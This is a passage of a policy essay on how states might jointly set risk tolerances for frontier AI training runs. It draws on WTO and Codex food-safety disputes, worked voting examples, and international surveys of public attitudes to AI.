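This rule is sensible for AI too. A cautious state could ask testers to spend a month instead of a day trying to draw out a dangerous ability, or to include skilled attackers as well as beginners, but it could not ask them to record failures as successes. The ruling gives legal support to the critics' claim that values affect how experts assess a risk, while preserving the defenders' claim that values should not dictate what experts find.

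Choosing the experts was almost as hard as interpreting the treaty. International organisations and the parties suggested 71 scientists, of whom 40 were available and 35 sent in their details. At least one party objected to 34 of those 35. The panel chose six, including two who had helped write the international assessments that the Europeans disputed. It argued that scientists routinely revise their views and that these two knew the subject best. The Appellate Body decided that consulting them had been improper, because they had to evaluate criticism of their own work. States would find it even harder to agree on experts for a frontier model, since many of the best-qualified people work for its developer or a competitor.

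The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against the new ban but did not settle whether the ban was lawful. According to the WTO (2008), the Europeans welcomed the ruling when members adopted it in November 2008, although their exports still faced sanctions. This was 27 years after the first European measure.

### A vote on lean pork

Four years later, the members of Codex voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean. An expert committee convened jointly by the UN's food and health agencies had concluded that the proposed limits would have no effect on human health. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) reports that members adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

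The two sides described the dispute differently. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) lists the vote among decisions that "affirmed the importance of science". The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) explains that the EU also had a scientific objection, because its food safety authority had found too little data to propose a limit and the EU could not rule out a risk to health. More data might have answered that objection, but it could not have answered the EU's other ones. EU governments also objected on grounds of animal welfare, and the EU already banned drugs used to promote growth. The Pig Site's *Europe Slams Codex over Ractopamine Decision* (2012) reports their argument that Codex manages risk and so should consider every relevant factor.

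The vote is good evidence that a dispute can continue even after experts reach a conclusion. It also shows that losing can have mild consequences in food law. National rules that follow a Codex standard are presumed lawful, so the vote gave exporters an advantage. But a stricter country can still defend its rules with its own assessment, and the EU kept its policy and did not have to accept the pork.

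### Where the food precedent stops

The agreement defines a country's appropriate level of protection as applying to life and health "within its territory". If Kenya refuses meat that contains ractopamine, Kenyans avoid the residues whatever people eat in Texas. Suppose instead that a company in Texas trains a model that might escape human control or help somebody make a pandemic virus. Kenya can ban the model, but a ban will not protect Kenya, or any other state, from a pandemic or other global catastrophe that the model helps cause.

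The country that hosts the developer therefore sets the risk tolerance for everyone. If several countries can train such models and each decides alone, the most tolerant country sets it. Another country that learns to train them can raise the world's risk, but cannot lower it by being careful. The Seoul commitments mention only a company's own government, so the other countries at risk have no more say than the people outside Brookhaven's laboratory had.

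Refusing the technology can even leave a cautious country worse off. In Jones's model, where *d* is the chance of extinction and *W*₁ and *W*₀ are welfare with and without the AI, a country with the power to prevent the AI should compare

(1 − *d*) × *W*₁ with *W*₀

but if another country will go ahead regardless, its choice is between

(1 − *d*) × *W*₁ and (1 − *d*) × *W*₀

The danger is now the same whether or not the country uses the AI, so the country should use it whenever *W*₁ is larger than *W*₀, even if it would have preferred that nobody built it. A developer therefore can't treat foreign sales as proof that foreigners accept the risk. Customers may be buying the AI for its benefits because they have to live with the danger either way.

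The food agreement is also the wrong kind of restraint for shared dangers. It limits how much caution an importing country can impose, but gives no country the right to stop another from producing something dangerous. In the hormone dispute, the sanctions fell on the more cautious side. A state threatened by a training run elsewhere would need a right to restrain the country taking the risk.

Each country can still set its own risk tolerance for many AI harms. It can keep a model out of its courts, forbid banks to use it for lending decisions or limit children's use of chatbots. These rules protect its citizens even if other countries do nothing, and two countries can reasonably disagree about whether faster loans are worth some unfair refusals. Limited deference suits these decisions about as well as it suits decisions about food.

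Fraud and cyberattacks are in between. Criminals abroad can use a model against Kenyans after Kenya has banned it, but better bank security would still reduce the losses. A country can act on its own risk tolerance at home to the extent that its measures change what happens to its people. If they change very little, it can only act on that tolerance by influencing decisions made elsewhere.

### Three states and one training run

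Suppose three states have to decide together whether a company may start a training run that carries some risk of a global catastrophe. The cautious state accepts a chance of at most 1 in 10,000, the moderate state 1 in 1,000, and the bold state 1 in 100. They use the same expert estimate of the risk, so they disagree only about how much risk is acceptable. The table shows the outcome under different decision rules.

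| Agreed estimate | Unanimity | Majority | The most tolerant state decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 1 in 2,000 | Stops | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 1 in 500 | Stops | Stops | Goes ahead |
| 1 in 50 | Stops | Stops | Stops |

At a risk of 1 in 2,000, the cautious state refuses the run and the others agree to it. A unanimity rule would block the run, but majority rule would allow it, and so would a rule that lets the bold state act alone. The cautious state keeps its own risk tolerance in the sense that nobody has made it change its mind, but under the last two rules its people face five times the risk it was willing to accept.

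If the estimate is 1 in 500, the moderate state changes sides, and the majority changes with it. No state's values have changed, but the estimate now exceeds the moderate state's limit. A fourfold difference between experts therefore decides whether the run goes ahead, which gives the cautious state a reason to promote higher estimates and the bold state a reason to promote lower ones. Governments that had agreed to leave the facts to experts would start arguing about who the experts are and what they should assume, as they did over hormones.

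Even the method of averaging can decide the vote. Suppose half the experts put the risk at 1 in 2,000 and half put it at 1 in 500. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is 1 in 800, and the majority blocks the run. The geometric mean, another common way to combine very small probabilities, is 1 in 1,000, which is just low enough for the moderate state to accept, so the run goes ahead. A statistician could choose between these methods without realising that the vote depended on it.

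The states also have to agree on whether a limit applies to each run or to all the runs in a year. If companies do ten runs in a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 1 in 200. The moderate state, with its limit of 1 in 1,000, would approve every run if the limit applied to each one, but would reject the year's work if it applied to the total, which matters more for a danger that could end everything.

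Without a shared estimate, even states with identical tolerances could take a risk that they all reject. Suppose five states can each train the same model, which is too dangerous by the standards of all five. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe enough, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An agreed estimate would help because one state's optimistic mistake would no longer be enough for the model to be trained.

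### Who should decide

The moral argument for unanimity is that nobody should have to face a risk of death that they have refused. If consent matters when a surgeon operates on one patient, it should matter when a company endangers a whole country. The Council of the EU (2012) made a related argument after the ractopamine vote. It regretted that Codex had adopted a standard by a majority of "merely two votes" and called consensus one of Codex's fundamental principles.

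Unanimity also gives every state a veto. The most cautious of nearly 200 states would decide for the rest, and a state with no objection to the risk could threaten to block a run to win concessions on something else. Codex members voted on ractopamine after discussing it for several years, and a unanimity rule would have left them without a standard.

A veto can also cause deaths, because the blocked model might have helped nurses diagnose patients in places with no doctors, or led to a better treatment for malaria. Rich countries with good hospitals can wait for these benefits more easily than poor ones. A state that blocks a model protects others from a risk but also imposes a loss on them, and they may not have agreed to either.

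The strength of this objection depends on the size of the risk and how much waiting would reduce it. A 1 in 2,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to four million expected deaths. Suppose a year's delay would halve the risk by giving engineers time to improve the safeguards, but 200,000 people whom the model could have saved would die in the meantime. The delay would prevent two million expected deaths, ten times as many as it caused. If the original risk were only 1 in 100,000, the same delay would prevent 40,000 expected deaths and cause five times as many.

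Poor countries therefore have a strong case against delay when the danger is small or waiting would not reduce it. Their case is much weaker when waiting would make the model considerably safer, especially if the calculation includes future generations. The case also depends on the benefits reaching those countries, so a company cannot justify the danger by pointing to patients who will never be able to afford its product.

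Majority voting prevents one state from blocking a decision, and it gives countries without frontier developers real influence, because there are many more of them. But a majority that wants the benefits could impose a risk of death on a large minority. States that lost the Codex vote could still keep their own rules, but states that lost a vote on a training run could do nothing to avoid the danger. That is a good reason to require more than a bare majority. Under a two-thirds rule, the ractopamine limits would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against, and they received 69.

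States would also have to decide how to weight votes. One vote for each state gives a few thousand islanders the same weight as more than a billion Indians. Votes in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the total. Switching from one system to the other could reverse a close decision even if neither the risk nor people's views of it had changed.

With a fixed ceiling, states would agree once on the highest acceptable risk and apply it to every developer. A ceiling set in advance, like a general guideline for judging chemicals, would be harder to relax for a favored company. Companies would also know the limit before spending money on a run. If the ceiling were 1 in 1,000 per year for the whole world, two runs that each carried a risk of 1 in 2,000 would use it up, and states would need a fair way to choose between competing developers.

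A ceiling on risk alone would treat a model that might cure a major disease the same as one that mainly improves advertising. Testers cannot measure the risk of catastrophe precisely enough to apply the ceiling directly, so states would also have to translate it into cruder conditions, as a national regulator would. They would still need unanimity or some kind of majority to choose the ceiling. The advantage is that they would argue about it once, instead of before every run.

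Compensation might persuade a cautious state to agree, because a larger benefit can raise the risk it is willing to accept. The bold state could offer free access to the model, a share of the profits or money for hospitals. If the cautious state then judged that the benefits outweighed the danger, it would be consenting to the risk rather than being outvoted.

The payment would have to be made in advance, because after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay or to sue. A poor country might also accept a small sum only because it badly needed the money, which would repeat the unfairness of the 1995 climate calculations that put a lower price on deaths in poor countries. The country's government might also keep the money while its citizens bear the danger. If states instead stop a run for everyone's safety, the richer ones could compensate countries that lose medical benefits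 by paying for treatment there, which would answer part of the objection to a veto.

The most defensible arrangement for catastrophic risks is probably a ceiling that a large majority of states adopts in advance, with help for countries that lose important benefits. It would give every state some influence without giving each one a veto. But states would no longer keep their own risk tolerances, because a cautious state could have to accept a ceiling it thought too high. None of these rules would bind a country that refused to join. Other countries could offer it trade benefits or threaten to withhold goods that that country's developers need, but a small state acting alone would have little to bargain with.

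### What people say they would accept

How hard it would be to agree on a ceiling depends on how much national risk tolerances differ. Most international surveys measure worry or trust rather than risk tolerance. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

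Other surveys find large differences between groups of countries or widespread worry. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. In June 2026, GZERO Media reported on a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security.

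Risk tolerance can't be inferred from any of these results. Someone who is worried may think a catastrophe is likely but accept the risk for the benefits. Even a calm person may be unwilling to accept a small chance of catastrophe, and be calm only because they think one is almost impossible. The difference between Americans and South Koreans could come from their beliefs about the facts, their values or their experiences with AI at work.

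*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

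People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and more modest in India. People in China also leaned towards safety, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people in countries with large AI industries and at earlier stages of development may care more about growth, which would fit the argument that delay does more harm to some populations than to others.

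Respondents in five of the seven countries surveyed preferred international regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national regulation. Because those two countries train most frontier models, their publics' agreement matters most for a shared limit, but they are the least interested in one. Across the seven countries, support for international regulation was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing. People may already roughly distinguish dangers a country can manage alone from dangers that cross borders.

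Lundgren and Tallberg measured a trade-off, but not how much risk respondents would accept. The proposals contained no probabilities, so a respondent who always chose safety might tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe or refuse a 1 in a million chance. The results therefore cannot show whether the countries' limits are close together or as far apart as in the three-state example.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Most would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers measure risk tolerance because the questions stated both the size of the risk and what people would gain or give up.

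They also suggest that Australians disagree widely. If half refuse a 1% risk for those benefits, the other half either accept it or are unsure. In the invented example, 1% is the bold state's limit. Yet 94% of the same sample wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, where the chance of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Some people may accept a 1% risk and also want that level of safety because they expect AI to bring enormous benefits, or because they find very small probabilities hard to compare. Before basing a ceiling on such answers, a government would need to check whether they changed when interviewers described the risk as 1 in 100 instead of 1%, or described smaller benefits.

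### What would settle the question

A better survey would put the same choices to people in many countries, including those with and without frontier developers. It could offer a fixed benefit, such as ten more years of healthy life, and vary the risk of catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. It should also ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, to separate their beliefs from their values. If the highest risk people would typically accept differed between countries by only a factor of two or three, one ceiling could suit most of them fairly well. If it differed a hundredfold, many states would have to bear a risk their people reject or give up benefits their people want.

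Governments also need to know how much they can protect their own people when another country takes the risk. They could test this with exercises in which some countries prepare for an AI-assisted outbreak or cyberattack and others do not. If preparation prevented nine-tenths of the expected harm, a cautious state could keep much of its risk tolerance by spending more on defence, but if it prevented almost none, the state would need a say in the other country's training run. Exercises would be less informative about a system that escaped human control, because nobody knows what it would do.

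Neither kind of evidence can show whether a majority has the right to expose a minority to a risk of extinction, or whether a veto is fair to people who need the benefits. Governments would have to settle these moral questions in a treaty. The clearest sign that smaller states had gained a real choice would be a frontier power stopping a training run it considered safe enough, because the risk exceeded a limit other countries had helped set.
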